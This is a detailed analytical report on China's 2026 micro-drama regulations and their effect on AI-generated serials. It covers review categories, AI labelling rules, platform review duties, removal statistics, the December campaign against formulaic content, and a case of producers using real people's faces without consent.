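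The AI team behind *Wanyao Tulu Zhuan* released a season roughly every two weeks. If a season counted as a title and fell into Category One, the twenty-day review could take longer than the production.

If the swordsman serial's budget were raised to 300,000 yuan, it would enter Category Two, and the provincial regulator would have to approve the finished version. Whether the studio also has to file before production depends on the province. Article 24 encourages provinces to cut paperwork and waiting times, which Shanghai had already done in its *上海市加快推进人工智能赋能微短剧高质量发展的若干措施*. Under that plan, Shanghai promises to decide on filings for "ordinary" micro-dramas, the old equivalent of Category Two, within two working days and on finished titles within five.

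At 800,000 yuan, the fantasy serial reaches Category One and needs the same filing and licence as the police story. If the studio filmed it with actors for the same money, the serial would return to Category Three. A studio could also divide a 600,000-yuan AI story into three seasons at 200,000 yuan each. Neither the Measures nor the August notice states whether a regulator would add the three budgets together.

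### What platforms must do

Platforms do most of the reviewing, because almost every AI title costs less than 300,000 yuan. Article 32 of the Measures makes each platform's chief editor fully responsible for the quality of its micro-dramas. The platform must choose someone who meets the regulator's requirements and report the name to the NRTA and the provincial authority. It must also keep records of who was responsible at each step, so that officials can trace a bad decision to a person.

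Under Article 33, platforms must verify the licence or approval document of each Category One or Two title and review every Category Three title before release. The article doesn't require a human reviewer, so the NRTA official's demand in November for full human review went further than the text. How platforms carry out that demand depends on enforcement. Platforms must also rate the credit of important accounts that distribute micro-dramas. Article 38 adds regular checks on producers and promoters and a way to remove them from the service.

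The Measures make an exception for short, non-professional videos that resemble micro-dramas. Platforms must monitor these videos and respond to problems, but they don't have to give each one a programme number. The exception makes sense for homemade sketches but is harder to apply to AI video, because one person can now make something that looks professional and the Measures don't define "non-professional".

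Article 37 requires platforms to review their recommendation algorithms regularly, including the data and the results, and to recommend high-quality titles first. Platforms may not use models that lead users into addiction or overspending, so when the official told them in November to correct addictive mechanisms, he was repeating an existing duty. A preference for live action would be new, because Article 37 favours high-quality micro-dramas of any kind.

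Article 30 might give the NRTA a basis for a live-action quota. It grants the agency "macro-control" (宏观调控) over the proportion of micro-dramas that platforms show, their timing and time slots, and which titles platforms recommend prominently. The article doesn't specify whether "proportion" means micro-dramas as a share of all programmes or one kind of micro-drama relative to the others. On the second reading, the NRTA could tell Hongguo to give live action a fifth of its front page. But the article sets no quota, so platforms have nothing to comply with until the agency announces one.

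### The AI notice and the national labelling rules

Article 34 requires producers and platforms that generate or produce micro-dramas with AI to follow the relevant national rules and put a notice in a conspicuous place in every episode. Beijing Youth Daily explained that this connects the Measures to the national rules on labelling AI-generated content (人工智能生成合成内容标识办法). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which supervises the internet, issued those rules with the NRTA and two ministries, and they took effect on 1 September 2025.

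The rules require two kinds of label. A visible label uses text, sound or graphics that people can readily notice. On a video, it must appear on the opening frame and in a suitable place around the player, and the provider may also add it in the middle or at the end. A hidden label in the file's metadata records that AI generated the content, the content's reference number, and the name or code of the service.

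The company that runs the video model must add the hidden label, and normally the visible one too. A customer may ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then explain the customer's duties in the user agreement and keep a record for at least six months. Whoever publishes the video must declare that it contains generated material and use the platform's labelling function.

The platform checks the video's metadata for a hidden label. If it finds one, it must tell viewers that the video is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader has declared the use of AI, it marks the video as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects other traces of AI, it marks the video as suspected of being AI-generated. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or conceal a label.

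For micro-dramas, the hidden label is the weaker part of this system because metadata often disappears when an editor joins hundreds of short clips and exports a new file. The platform may then have to rely on the producer's declaration or its own detection software. Article 34 helps by making both the producer and the platform responsible for a visible notice. The words "every episode" also matter, because someone who arrives from a promotional clip may start in the middle of the serial.

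It is unclear how much AI use makes an AI notice necessary. Article 34 sets no minimum share, unlike the August notice, which counts a title as an AI drama only if it is mainly AI-generated. A palace romance with human actors and an AI-generated palace, for example, can therefore count as live-action for its budget category and still need an AI notice.

Read literally, "generate or produce with AI" might cover a filmed serial whose writer drafted the dialogue with a chatbot. Nearly every micro-drama would then carry the notice, making it useless to viewers. The national labelling rules suggest a more sensible limit. They take their list of services that need visible labels from China's 2023 rules on "deep synthesis", which apply where generated or altered material might confuse or mislead the public. By that test, a producer has to disclose a generated face, voice or realistic setting, but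 not the use of colour-correction software. The test works poorly for comic dramas, since few viewers would mistake a cartoon for live-action footage. Their producers should still add the notice, because Article 34 makes no exception for style.

The notice tells viewers how the pictures were made. Even with the notice, a producer needs consent under other laws to use a real person's face or voice.

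### The moss-flower mark

On the day the Measures took effect, the NRTA introduced a common mark for micro-dramas, a gold moss flower on a red background (苔花标). The name refers to a line by the Qing-dynasty poet Yuan Mei about a flower as small as a grain of rice that blooms like a peony. According to ifeng, the mark appears for three seconds at the start and then stays in the top right corner of every episode. Films, television dramas and web series already had their own marks.

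AI dramas get a separate version of the mark. It combines seal script, an ancient style of Chinese writing, with a letter A that resembles 人, the character for "person". Xinhua said the design refers to technology that serves people. The producer adds the mark before delivering the drama, the platform checks it, and provincial regulators supervise both. Nobody may crop or recolour the mark, or pair it with an invented licence number.

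Reports differ on how many titles must carry the mark. TechNode reported that it was for a special category of micro-dramas and that new titles in that category were due to adopt it by the end of October. Xinhua reported that Categories One and Two began using it on 1 September and that platforms would extend it to all of Category Three by the end of October. Xinhua's account is more detailed and better fits the purpose of a common mark. The difference is large because a mark limited to Category One would exclude almost all AI dramas.

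The news site ifeng listed eleven licensed titles in the first batch, including *Nanhai No. 1* (南海一号) and *God of Cookery 2026* (食神2026). Beijing Youth Daily reported that Beijing's regulator had issued six licences and five filing numbers on 1 September. These are very probably the same eleven titles, in which case only six had full licences.

The AI mark identifies a title that has gone through review as an AI drama, while the notice in Article 34 warns viewers about generated material. A filmed serial with a few generated scenes would have the ordinary mark and still need the notice. It is less clear whether a fully generated serial needs both. A small stylised A in the corner may not tell a casual viewer much, so a producer would be wise to add a notice in plain words.

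### Penalties

The Measures set only one fine of their own. Article 46 allows a warning and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan for a producer who departs from the filed story, a platform that shows a version other than the approved one, or an applicant who moves a pending title to another regulator. State Council guidance from 2021 generally limits fines in departmental rules to that amount, so the NRTA probably couldn't have set a higher one without special approval.

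For more serious offences, the Measures refer to the Broadcasting and Television Administration Regulation, which the State Council first issued in 1997. Article 44 of the Measures covers showing a micro-drama without authorisation and refers to Article 50 of the regulation, which sets a penalty of a warning, confiscation of illegal income and a fine of up to 20,000 yuan. Article 45 of the Measures covers banned content. Officials first order a correction and may suspend new episodes. In serious cases, they apply Article 49 of the regulation, with a fine of 10,000 to 50,000 yuan. Articles 49 and 50 of the regulation also allow the authorities to revoke a licence if the case is serious enough.

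A platform that shows a slightly different cut of an approved drama therefore risks a larger fine than one that shows banned content. This is because the regulation is old, and its fines were set when the typical offender was a local television station.

The fines also affect large and small companies differently. A single fine can exceed what the cheapest AI contractors earned from the job. Hongguo has about 20 billion yuan in advertising income. If that is a yearly figure, the company earns 100,000 yuan in less than three minutes. Large platforms have more to fear from orders to remove titles or suspend updates, and ultimately from losing their licences.

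The chapter on legal liability sets no specific penalty for using an addictive algorithm, failing to recommend good titles first or leaving out the AI notice. Authorities can pursue a missing notice through the national labelling rules, which rely on other laws to deal with offenders. Enforcement of the algorithm duties depends more on the regulator's everyday influence over the platforms.

### What changed between June and July

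The NRTA published its draft on 24 June and accepted comments until 23 July. It adopted the final text four days later. The final text is close to the draft and has the same wording on AI notices, algorithms and the regulator's power over proportions.

The change from the draft most relevant to AI is an added comma. In several articles, the draft applied to the 拍摄制作 of micro-dramas, which could mean "filming and production" as a single process. An AI studio could have argued that this wording didn't cover it because it never films anything. The final text has 拍摄、制作, using the Chinese comma that separates items in a list. This makes filming and production separate activities, so the studio's argument is much harder to make.

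The argument was never strong, because the draft already had an article on AI, defined micro-dramas without requiring a camera, and used "production" alone in some provisions. The NRTA also published its AI thresholds the day after the draft. The comma closes a small gap in the wording, unless it was only a copy-editor's correction. The NRTA made other changes of that kind, such as replacing one Chinese term for copyright with another.

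Other edits changed the rules on religious content and credits. The draft banned content that violated state religious policy or insulted religious belief. The final text instead bans inciting people to undermine that policy, and it drops the wording on insulting belief. It still bans promoting cults and superstition. It also removes a sentence that left the form and order of cast and crew credits to their contracts. Writers and directors still have a right to a prominent credit, but the Measures no longer include a rule on how to settle credits for actors and others.

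The final text lets the NRTA handle Category Two filings from companies that apply to it directly, or delegate those filings and reviews to the provinces. It drops the draft's mention of routine patrols and spot checks as methods of supervision, but officials can still use both because the article keeps their general power to inspect. Article 1 no longer names the broadcasting regulation as the legal basis and refers only to "relevant state provisions", although the articles on penalties still rely on that regulation.

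### Live action and creative freedom

The final text doesn't reserve any advantage for human actors. Article 6 encourages new technology and supports "excellent" micro-dramas, and Article 9 provides for awards on the same basis, so an AI drama could qualify for support or an award.

Article 31 favours expensive dramas. It encourages platforms to give scheduling priority to titles with a licence or an approval document, which puts Categories One and Two ahead of Category Three. This might help live action indirectly, because nearly all AI titles are in Category Three, but so are ordinary live-action ones. An AI drama also needs only 300,000 yuan to reach Category Two, while a live-action one needs 1 million.

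Another objection is that the rules could curb creative freedom, as He (2025) argued of the earlier restrictions in *Tighter Control Over Micro Drama Industry in China*. One viewer in the article, a 20-year-old student in Wuhan, loved a serial about a woman who comes back to life and takes revenge on the husband who hurt her. Article 25 does not ban revenge or reincarnation, but it does ban promoting superstition, playing up violence and offending "public order and good morals", and a nervous reviewer could object to such a story on any of these grounds.

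According to Wang Peng, the NRTA's answer for the 2024 notice was that different levels of review make the process faster and more precise. This is a fair reply on speed, since most producers avoid the state process altogether and Shanghai's deadlines show that a province can review a title in days. But it doesn't address the worry about vague bans, which apply equally to all three categories. A licence also isn't final, because Article 22 lets the NRTA order changes or stop a broadcast whenever it considers this to be in the public interest.

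Small producers have less protection in one respect. An applicant in Category One is entitled to a decision within 20 days and to written reasons for a refusal, and regulators follow the same model for Category Two. The Measures give producers in Category Three neither a deadline nor a right to reasons. A platform can hold an 80,000-yuan serial for a month or reject it without explanation, and the studio may have no remedy beyond its contract with the platform.

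## Removals, human review and the December campaign

Platforms approve almost every AI title themselves, so the NRTA depends heavily on removing bad ones after release. On 17 September Wang Xiaoliang said the authorities had removed 68,000 micro-dramas since the start of the year and had told platforms to act against more than 1,200 accounts. More than 90% of the content involved AI-made dramas, Cui Can reported for China.org.cn.

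More than 90% of the titles released in the first eight months were also AI-made, so an inspector who picked new titles at random would have found about the same percentage. The figure therefore doesn't show that AI dramas break the rules more often than live-action ones.

"More than 90%" is too vague to show whether the authorities removed AI titles at a higher rate than others. If all 68,000 removed titles were among the 430,000 released by the end of August, what Wang said fits either result. AI could have made 91% of the releases and 98% of the removed titles, which would mean the authorities took down 17% of AI titles and 3.5% of the rest. It could also have made 95% of the releases and 91% of the removed titles, which would mean they took down 15% of AI titles and 28% of the rest.

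Some of the removed titles probably came out before 2026, when live action had a larger share of production. This makes it a little more likely that AI dramas were over-represented among the removals. But some inspections covered only AI dramas. Hongguo's chief editor, Le Li, told an industry conference in May that the app had removed more than 10,000 AI dramas since 7 April in a campaign against low-quality ones, according to Huxiu.

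Still, 68,000 titles equal nearly a sixth of all those released by August. According to 钛媒体's *2026年AI短剧* (2026), Kuaishou announced in June 2025 that it had blocked, corrected or removed just over a hundred offending titles, and WeChat had removed nearly a hundred. In April 2026, Hongguo dealt with 3,522 titles in one week and restricted uploads by companies that had repeatedly broken the rules.

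### Three official totals

The NRTA has since published two more totals. Yicai carried the November figures and People's Daily the December ones.

| Announced | Removals | What the number counts | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | 68,000 | Titles | Over 1,200 |
| 6 November | 75,000 | Titles (部) | Over 1,500 |
| 1 December | 195,000 harmful or vulgar; a further 280,000 formulaic ones "cleaned up" | Title-instances (部次) | Not given |

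Between September and November, total removals rose by only 7,000 in 50 days, or 140 a day, compared with about 260 a day from January to mid-September. If the totals were up to date when officials announced them, removals slowed just after the Measures took effect. Hongguo's own figures also suggest that much of the enforcement happened in the spring. By 27 October the app had acted against 20,426 low-quality or formulaic titles, only about twice the number of AI dramas it had removed by May.

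The total then appears to jump by 120,000 in 25 days. That would be 4,800 titles a day, more than twice as many as producers were releasing. A change in what the NRTA counted is the more likely explanation, though platforms might have reached that rate by working through old titles. A title-instance (部次) is one occurrence of a title, so a serial that three platforms remove can count three times. Yicai Global's *China Cracks Down on Micro-Drama Boom, Tightens Safeguards to Protect Minors* (2026) leaves out this distinction and gives the figure as 195,000 micro-dramas.

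The two December figures total 475,000, or 86% of the titles released in the first ten months. If they were all different titles, most of the year's catalogue would have disappeared, and viewers would have noticed. "Cleaned up" (清理) is a looser term than "taken offline" (下线), which the NRTA used for harmful titles, and might include moving a serial down the rankings. The November figure of 75,000 is therefore the best guide to how many titles the authorities have removed.

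The NRTA also reported removing 42,000 pieces of content with stolen faces or voices, more than 959,000 vulgar promotional items and more than 44 million viewer comments.

### How many people full human review needs

In November and again in December, the NRTA told platforms to carry out full human review (全量人审) of every title. The official count was 430,000 titles in the 243 days to the end of August, or about 1,770 a day. If each title lasts 80 minutes, watching one day's releases once takes about 2,360 hours. That would require about 390 reviewers each watching six hours a day, or about 550 if they work five days a week.

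The 80-minute running time is an assumption. A Zhengzhou studio that ifeng described in August made a title of 60 to 80 episodes, so 80 minutes is reasonable if each episode lasts a little over a minute. The cheapest titles may be shorter, since the lowest prices per minute and per title that Huxiu reported in December suggest roughly 50 to 70 minutes. The work would take about 250 people each day if titles ran 50 minutes, and 590 if they ran two hours.

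Each platform also has to review its own copy. Twelve platforms attended the NRTA's December meeting, including shopping apps such as Taobao and Pinduoduo. If the average title goes to three platforms, the platforms together need about 1,200 reviewers on any given day. If every title needs a second viewing, because a colleague checks the decision or the studio submits a corrected version, they need about 2,400.

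A large platform can afford to have someone watch every title. If a reviewer costs 100 yuan an hour, including overheads, one viewing of an 80-minute title costs about 133 yuan, or around 1% of the price of even a very cheap AI drama. At Hongguo's previous intake of up to 2,000 titles a day, watching each one once would cost the app less than 100 million yuan a year, about 0.5% of its reported advertising income.

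The NRTA also wants platforms to clean up titles that are already online, which is harder. The nearly 550,000 titles from January to October would take more than 700,000 hours to watch. A staff of 390 would need about ten months and could not review anything new in that time. To finish in December, the platforms would need almost 4,000 people for the backlog alone, even if each title had to be checked on only one platform. A platform short of reviewers could instead take titles down first and review them later.

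These calculations assume that someone watches every minute at normal speed. At double speed, the work would need half as many people. The NRTA's published text doesn't define full human review, and a platform might argue that an employee who looks at a few clips flagged by software has reviewed the whole serial.

Huxiu reported in June that platforms were checking AI dramas frame by frame and rejecting some even after several rounds of changes. Some teams gave up their guaranteed payment, the fixed sum a platform pays however a title performs, in return for easier review. This suggests that how strictly a platform checked a title depended partly on how much of its own money was at risk. Huxiu, Yicai and 钛媒体 do not report how many people any platform employs to review micro-dramas.

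钛媒体 writes that review is now moving from spot checks to full coverage. Since 1 September, platforms have been legally required to review every low-budget title before release. If they were still relying on spot checks in the autumn, they were not meeting that requirement, and the December order would be an attempt to enforce it as well as a demand for more staff.

### What a reviewer can see

A reviewer who watches a whole serial can catch a vulgar scene, gratuitous violence or a missing AI notice. They can also notice that the hero is a police officer, which makes the story a special subject that needs a state licence. People are better than software at judging context, such as whether a slap is abuse or a joke.

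A face used without permission is much harder to catch. The reviewer may recognise a film star, but not a model whose photographs someone took from social media. Even if the reviewer recognises the face, the producer may have paid to use it, so the reviewer has to ask for the consent document and check that it covers this use. The same is true of voices.

One reviewer also cannot remember enough titles to spot most copied plots. Someone who watches 80-minute serials for six hours a day gets through about 1,100 in a working year, or 0.2% of the titles released from January to October. The original may even be a novel that the reviewer has never read. Software that compares footage can catch the simplest copies, where the same serial is uploaded under a new title. If a studio feeds the old script into a video model and generates new faces, the footage no longer matches, and the platform has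 to compare scripts instead.

Formulaic plots are a different problem because each serial can comply with the rules. 钛媒体 points out that the trouble with stories about domineering chief executives or second lives is that there are far too many of them. Reviewers could correctly approve every such serial and viewers would still get the same story over and over. To change that, a platform has to limit how many it accepts or how often it recommends them.

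### The eight measures of 1 December

On 6 November, the day after the speech on live action and AI, news emerged that the NRTA had begun a campaign against vulgar and formulaic micro-dramas, which was to run from 1 November to the end of December. According to Xinhua, the agency acted because the quality of AI dramas was uneven and AI was helping vulgar content return. The campaign covers soft pornography, unsuitable children's dramas, money worship, dramas on special subjects that producers have not filed for approval, and stolen faces and voices. It also covers serials re-released with a new title or new character names.

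The NRTA set out eight measures at a meeting on 1 December, probably as part of the November campaign. If so, platforms had a month left to carry them out. The meeting's Chinese name, 推进会, means one held to push forward work already under way, but Xinhua's English service and Lu and Jiang (2026), in *China tightens micro-drama oversight, targeting vulgar content and addictive viewing*, describe it as the launch of a campaign.

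The meeting carried more weight than the November speech. He Biao, the NRTA's deputy head, addressed executives from the main platforms, and representatives of Douyin, Tencent and Kuaishou also spoke. On the same day, the Communist Party journal *Qiushi* published an article by Xi Jinping about making the internet a place for ideological guidance and moral education. The measures were presented at the meeting as a way to carry out Xi's instructions, which makes them risky for a platform to ignore.

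People's Daily published the measures in detail.

| Subject | What the NRTA demands | Who is most affected |
|---|---|---|
| Vulgar and harmful content | Remove it, and clean up charts, feeds, titles and promotional clips | Both kinds of drama |
| Stock plots | Greatly reduce their share; stop promoting them through algorithms, search and menus | Romance and revenge stories of both kinds |
| Minors | Stricter review of children's titles; a special mode for young viewers | Both kinds of drama |
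| Compulsive viewing | End cash rewards by the end of the year; improve recommendations; show more break reminders | Free apps |
| User uploads | Send all of them through a dedicated entrance and review them all | Individual creators, many of whom use AI |
| Review | Full human review, better standards and training, and a clean-up of existing titles | Mainly AI, because of its volume |
| Platform licences | Check qualifications and internal systems; stop unlicensed broadcasting | Platforms |
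| Penalties | Public criticism and suspension of updates during the campaign | Anyone who breaks the rules |

People's Daily's text of the measures mentions neither AI nor live-action drama. The NRTA announced the rules, which apply to both, less than four weeks after an official had promised to support live-action dramas and regulate AI-made ones. Yicai confirms that the campaign covers live-action as well as AI dramas, and professional companies as well as individuals.

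The measure on stock plots could hurt a live-action company more than a maker of AI comic dramas. It covers five kinds of story: domineering chief executives, rebirth, an underdog's comeback, sweet romance and time travel. Live-action producers have relied on chief executives and sweet romances for years. Tales of immortals and monsters, which suit the comic style, are not on the list, though many of them also include a comeback or a rebirth. Changing genre could also be harder for a live-action company, which may own a set built to look like a chief executive's office, than for an AI studio, which can write new prompts.

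The NRTA didn't say how far the share of these plots has to fall, or whether "share" refers to titles, recommendations or viewing. It also didn't say how a platform should classify a story. One of the biggest AI hits of the autumn, *Chixie Ru Song* (持械入宋), follows five modern special-forces soldiers who end up in the last years of the Northern Song dynasty. Its makers had released eleven seasons and more than 1,100 episodes, and by 7 November they were reporting more than 12 billion plays. The series is a time-travel story, but it is also the kind of careful work that the NRTA says it wants. According to 钛媒体, viewers argue in the comments about whether it gets Song officialdom and travel permits right.

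A platform that classifies by keyword would have to stop promoting that serial, but could keep promoting a dull copy of another one if its producer labelled it a story of "personal growth". Removing a word such as "rebirth" from a menu makes these dramas harder to find but does not improve them. The limits on recommendations are likely to have more effect, because they reduce a producer's revenue share.

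Guo Xiaowei, a Beijing lawyer whom Lu and Jiang interviewed, warned platforms not to confuse problems in a drama's content with problems in its distribution. He said that a rich character doesn't prove a serial promotes materialism, and that a decision to remove a title should name the episode, the scene and the rule it broke. Such detail would help makers of low-budget titles most, since the Measures give them no right to written reasons from a platform.

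For individual creators, the dedicated entrance closes a route around the usual review, but it may also slow down some of the more original work. A creator who uses the name Yemengren (夜梦人) worked alone to make all eight episodes of *The Ugly Fox* (丑狐), an AI drama based on the strange tales of Chinese folklore. Yemengren tried 60 or 70 versions of the fox's face to avoid the perfect features of most AI characters. The first episode had more than 100 million plays within three days. A single creator has no compliance department, and an extra week of questions from a reviewer is a bigger setback for that person than for a studio with ten other titles in progress.

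The NRTA said the main platforms had already begun to stop paying people to watch, and had introduced break reminders and a "time lock" to curb compulsive viewing. It set an end-of-year deadline for removing the cash feature completely, so some version of it presumably remained. The agency is also considering further steps. According to QuestMobile figures cited by Caixin, the average user spent 26 hours a month on micro-dramas in 2026, up from four hours three years earlier. The concern about compulsive viewing applies as much to live-action micro-dramas as to AI-made ones.

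Yicai reports that platforms must also give high-quality titles their own section, a fixed place on the home page and pinned recommendations. People's Daily's text has only a general commitment to guide and support such work. An excellent AI drama would qualify under either version.

The NRTA has opened a complaints channel and is forming groups of viewers, experts and journalists to watch the platforms. It is also speeding up work on detailed rules for applying the Measures. If those rules define full human review and stock plots, some of the December demands could still apply after the campaign ends.

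### Paused projects and rumoured limits

Screenshots of chats spread rumours on 1 December that Hongguo would remove 150,000 titles that month, accept only 500 new ones a day and refuse stories about rebirth or flaunting wealth. The NRTA published its measures that evening. According to another rumour, the limit at some platforms was about 200 titles a day, or 6,000 a month.

People at platforms and production companies told Huxiu that figures such as 500 and 200 were inaccurate, and that platforms usually adjust their practice as circumstances change. Neither statement means that there are no limits. Caixin wrote in its summary of the campaign that micro-dramas would be released in limited numbers, but the NRTA's published text sets no limit on total releases. A platform could still set one as a simple way to comply.

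A limit of 500 titles a day would cut Hongguo's intake by up to three-quarters. If the app went on accepting about 100 live-action titles a day, the number of AI titles could fall from about 1,900 to 400. The app would then need about 110 reviewers a day, instead of about 440, to watch each title once. A plan for such a limit is therefore believable, even if the rumoured number is wrong.

The head of a script studio, whom Yicai calls Sun Yang, said companies would compete to obtain quotas rather than to produce the most. He fears that without clear rules, quotas would go to companies with the right connections. An AI creator whom Yicai calls Xia Lei expects limits to push producers into exclusive deals with one platform, because they could no longer count on releasing a title everywhere. Exclusive deals would at least reduce repeat reviews.

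When Yicai published its report on 2 December, the platforms had not commented or given creators formal instructions. Producers were already checking their scripts, and the head of one company asked a screenwriter whether it would be cheaper to change an existing script or start again. An individual creator expected a decision within days, but the review date then moved to 2027.

By 4 December, Huxiu had found more concrete effects. One contractor had paused every project waiting to start filming and was asking for "inspirational, positive" scripts instead. Another company told its staff that it would concentrate on better titles and make fewer AI dramas. An employee of an AI drama company said it was laying people off and that "the whole editing department is gone". Platforms told some producers that further checks would delay their titles. Some viewers were halfway through a serial when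 it disappeared.

The paused projects were probably live-action, since the contractor had been about to start filming. If so, live-action crews were among the first to lose work in a campaign that followed a promise to support them. The live-action producer Huxiu interviewed thought the campaign might free some space for filmed dramas and longer series, but doubted that small companies could survive by spending three months on one title, since a better title is no more certain to become a hit.

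The layoffs are hard to attribute to the campaign because AI companies were already in trouble. The first AI drama from Yiheng Yishu (壹横壹竖), a Hangzhou company, drew nearly 2 billion plays and led Hongguo's comic-drama chart for eight days. The company grew from just over 20 people to more than 100 in three months. In September it took in 500,000 yuan but spent more than 1 million on wages and computing. A month later, it had just over 30 people, Huxiu reported on 29 November. Better video models had made its methods for controlling characters and shots much less valuable. The price of a high-quality AI comic drama had fallen from as much as 10,000 yuan a minute to 500 yuan.

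Before the December measures came out, a person at a leading company had also predicted that a number of contractors would close in 2027. Low prices and too many titles had already made these failures likely, and the campaign probably speeds them up. The campaign explains the closures less well than it explains the sudden delays and disappearing serials, which platforms control directly.

On 5 December, 钛媒体 said the campaign had ended the strategy of releasing huge numbers of titles to win traffic. This is a reasonable forecast, but four days of anecdotes aren't enough to establish it, and there is no release count for December yet.

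### Releases before and after 1 September

Release counts show no fall around 1 September, when the Measures took effect. *广电总局：前8个月上线微短剧中AI剧超九成* (白, 2026) gives Wang's total of 430,000 titles for January to August, and Huxiu gives 490,000 for January to September. *2026年已上线55万部微短剧 超94%为AI制作* (Caixin, 2026) gives 550,000 up to early November, which matches the NRTA's ten-month total. September and October therefore each added about 60,000 titles.

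This is above the January–August average of 54,000 a month, but a slow start to the year lowered that average. The first quarter had about 122,000 AI dramas. If those were 95% of all titles, the total was about 128,000, which leaves about 302,000 for April to August.

| Period in 2026 | New titles (approximate) | Per day |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 128,000 | 1,430 |
| April–August | 302,000 | 1,970 |
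| September | 60,000 | 2,000 |
| October | 60,000 | 1,940 |

On these figures, output grew in the spring and then stayed level, with no visible change when the Measures took effect. That would fit the official goal of holding volume steady, although producers seem to have reached this level months before anyone announced the goal.

The comparison combines the NRTA's totals with a first-quarter count from an unknown compiler. Using TechNode's first-half total of 367,000 instead would change the result completely. It would leave only 63,000 titles for July and August together, making September's output almost double the monthly average for those two months. The table is more believable because TechNode's figures already conflict with the NRTA's on the share of AI titles, but the evidence for the table is weak.

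Rounding makes the September figure even less certain. If each total is accurate only to the nearest 10,000, the true number could be between 50,000 and 70,000. A fall or rise of several thousand titles after 1 September might therefore not show in the figures.

The official AI share rose from "over 90%" for January to August to "over 94%" for January to October, but this doesn't prove that AI's share grew after the Measures took effect. A 94% share over the ten months means about 517,000 AI-made titles. At most 120,000 of those came out in September and October, since that was the total number of titles for the two months. At least 397,000 must therefore have come out by the end of August, so AI's share was already at least 92% by then and may have been 94%.

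Even with better counts, the effect of the Measures would be uncertain. Platforms still reviewed most AI titles under the new rules, as they had before, so there was little reason to expect a sudden drop in output. AI production also became cheaper in the autumn, and a free micro-drama service inside WeChat, which gave producers another place to release their work, attracted wide attention in October. Both changes could have increased output while stricter review reduced it.

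The sources therefore don't show whether the Measures changed the number of releases. The effect of the December campaign should be easier to judge, because a limit close to the rumoured ones would be visible even in rounded totals. If producers kept releasing 60,000 titles a month in November and December, the total for 2026 would be about 670,000. If November was normal but Hongguo's limit of 500 a day applied to the whole country in December, only about 15,000 titles would be released that month, and the total would be about 625,000.

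## Faces, voices and stories used without permission: the Peach Blossom Hairpin case

In March 2026, a model and a stylist each found what they said was their own face on a villain in *Peach Blossom Hairpin* (桃花簪), an AI drama on Hongguo. Neither had agreed to appear in it. Newsgd's *Outcry over AI images in drama series* reports that the drama had more than 40 million views on the app when several bloggers accused its makers of copying their faces, outfits and make-up.

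Xu and Romero (2026) interviewed two of them for the news agency AFP in *‘Clearly me’*. Christine Li, a 26-year-old model in Hangzhou, heard about the drama from her fans. The character with her face slapped women and mistreated animals. Li said she recognised the photographs the makers had used, a set from two years earlier that she had posted on social media. She is almost certainly the model whom Chinese reports call Qihai (七海), since both have the same lawyer. The stylist, who uses the name Baicai (白菜), specialises in traditional Chinese dress and had posted pictures of himself in costume on Xiaohongshu, a photo-sharing app. His likeness played the sleazy husband of Li's character. Both showed the reporters their photographs and the matching characters, and the resemblance was strong.

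The drama kept running for days after the complaints, while someone quietly replaced the disputed characters. In a filmed serial, that would have meant reshooting every scene they appeared in. Easy replacement helps a producer correct a mistake, but it can also erase the evidence before the victim has saved it.

Hongguo removed the whole series on 3 April and barred the producer from uploading anything new for 15 days. According to TechNode's *ByteDance short drama platform responds to AI face theft claims* (2026), the platform had reviewed a complaint for 72 hours and concluded that the producer could not show it had used the material properly. That broke the platform's rules and the producer's contract.

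Hongguo asked the producer for proof of permission and got none, so it did not have to decide whether anyone had copied Li's photographs. That test is much easier for a victim to meet than the one a court would apply. The producer has never confirmed whether the photographs served as templates. The fifteen-day penalty was light, though. A fast AI team needs about that long to make one season, and neither TechNode nor Newsgd mentions any repayment of what the drama had earned.

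It was unclear whom to sue. Xu and Romero found two candidates, a company linked to the verified Douyin account that had also published the series and another company listed as the producer in an official filing system. Neither replied. Li's lawyer, Zhao Yijie, said that producers can hide behind temporary companies and that some allegedly use servers abroad. The programme number that every new title has needed since September should make producers easier to trace, but it won't help anyone collect damages from a company with no money.

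### The 670 works

A few days after removing the drama, Hongguo announced that it had checked 15,000 works for misused material and dealt with 670 of them (about 4.5%), mostly by removing them. DoNews' *85花顶流硬刚“短剧一哥”，红果遭遇肖像权大考* quotes the notice, which also reports that 1,718 titles were removed in the first quarter for breaches of all kinds.

The check covered more than stolen faces. A DoNews news summary from 7 April lists cartoon characters, game characters and actors' images among the material that creators had taken. Some later reports treat the 670 as a count of stolen faces, but the number of works that used a real person's face must have been smaller, and Hongguo didn't publish it.

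Film stars were complaining at the same time. Qilu Evening News dates a statement from the actress Yang Zi's studio to 20 March, before most people had heard of *Peach Blossom Hairpin*. The studios of the actors Yi Yangqianxi and Deng Wei followed on 5 and 6 April. Hongguo's customer service replied that AI dramas were a new type of content and that review might be imperfect.

In a notice of 17 November, reported by CCTV Finance, Hongguo said that by the end of October it had blocked, removed or repaired 43,992 works suspected of infringing someone's likeness. It said it had caught 99% of them itself, before release. It had also received more than 1,500 complaints about likenesses since April, and found fairly clear infringement in about 60% of them.

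These figures are roughly consistent. One per cent of 43,992 is about 440 works, and 60% of 1,500 is about 900 complaints, so each work that got through would have drawn about two valid complaints on average. Hongguo's total is higher than the 42,000 removals for stolen faces and voices that the NRTA reported in December, probably because viewers never saw most of the works Hongguo counted.

The 99% covers only the cases Hongguo finds or hears about, so it is not a detection rate. Fans of Yang Zi will notice her face within hours, but a stranger whose holiday photograph was used to create a minor villain may never find out. Baicai told AFP there were probably plenty of cases with unknown victims.

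### How a generated face comes to resemble a real one

The reference pictures that keep a character's face consistent are usually a sheet of front, side and back views. If a team builds the sheet from somebody's photographs, that person's face goes into every episode. Li believes this happened to her. Teams also have a technical reason to use real photographs, which give more natural and stable results than an invented face, according to a producer identified as Ziming in DoNews' *下架4万部，撞脸明星的AI短剧攻防战* (2026).

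A team can avoid using photographs by describing the face in words, generating many candidates and choosing one. The director of *The Girl Who Was Laid Off* said she created its heroine, Fang Taozi, this way, with a lot of retouching. Viewers still argued that Fang Taozi looked like a star. Image models learn from pictures on the internet, where celebrities appear far more often than anyone else, so a request for a handsome man or a beautiful woman tends to produce a face that resembles a celebrity's.

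Even a properly licensed reference may not prevent a resemblance. Ziming showed DoNews footage in which the hero's face changed into the actor Xiao Zhan's for a few shots, although the prompts and the reference sheet were both in order. This tends to happen when the character turns away, a hand covers the face or the light changes. The reference then gives the model too little information, and the model fills the gap from what it learned in training. ByteDance's guide to Seedance 2.0 lists a face that changes halfway through a video as a typical fault.

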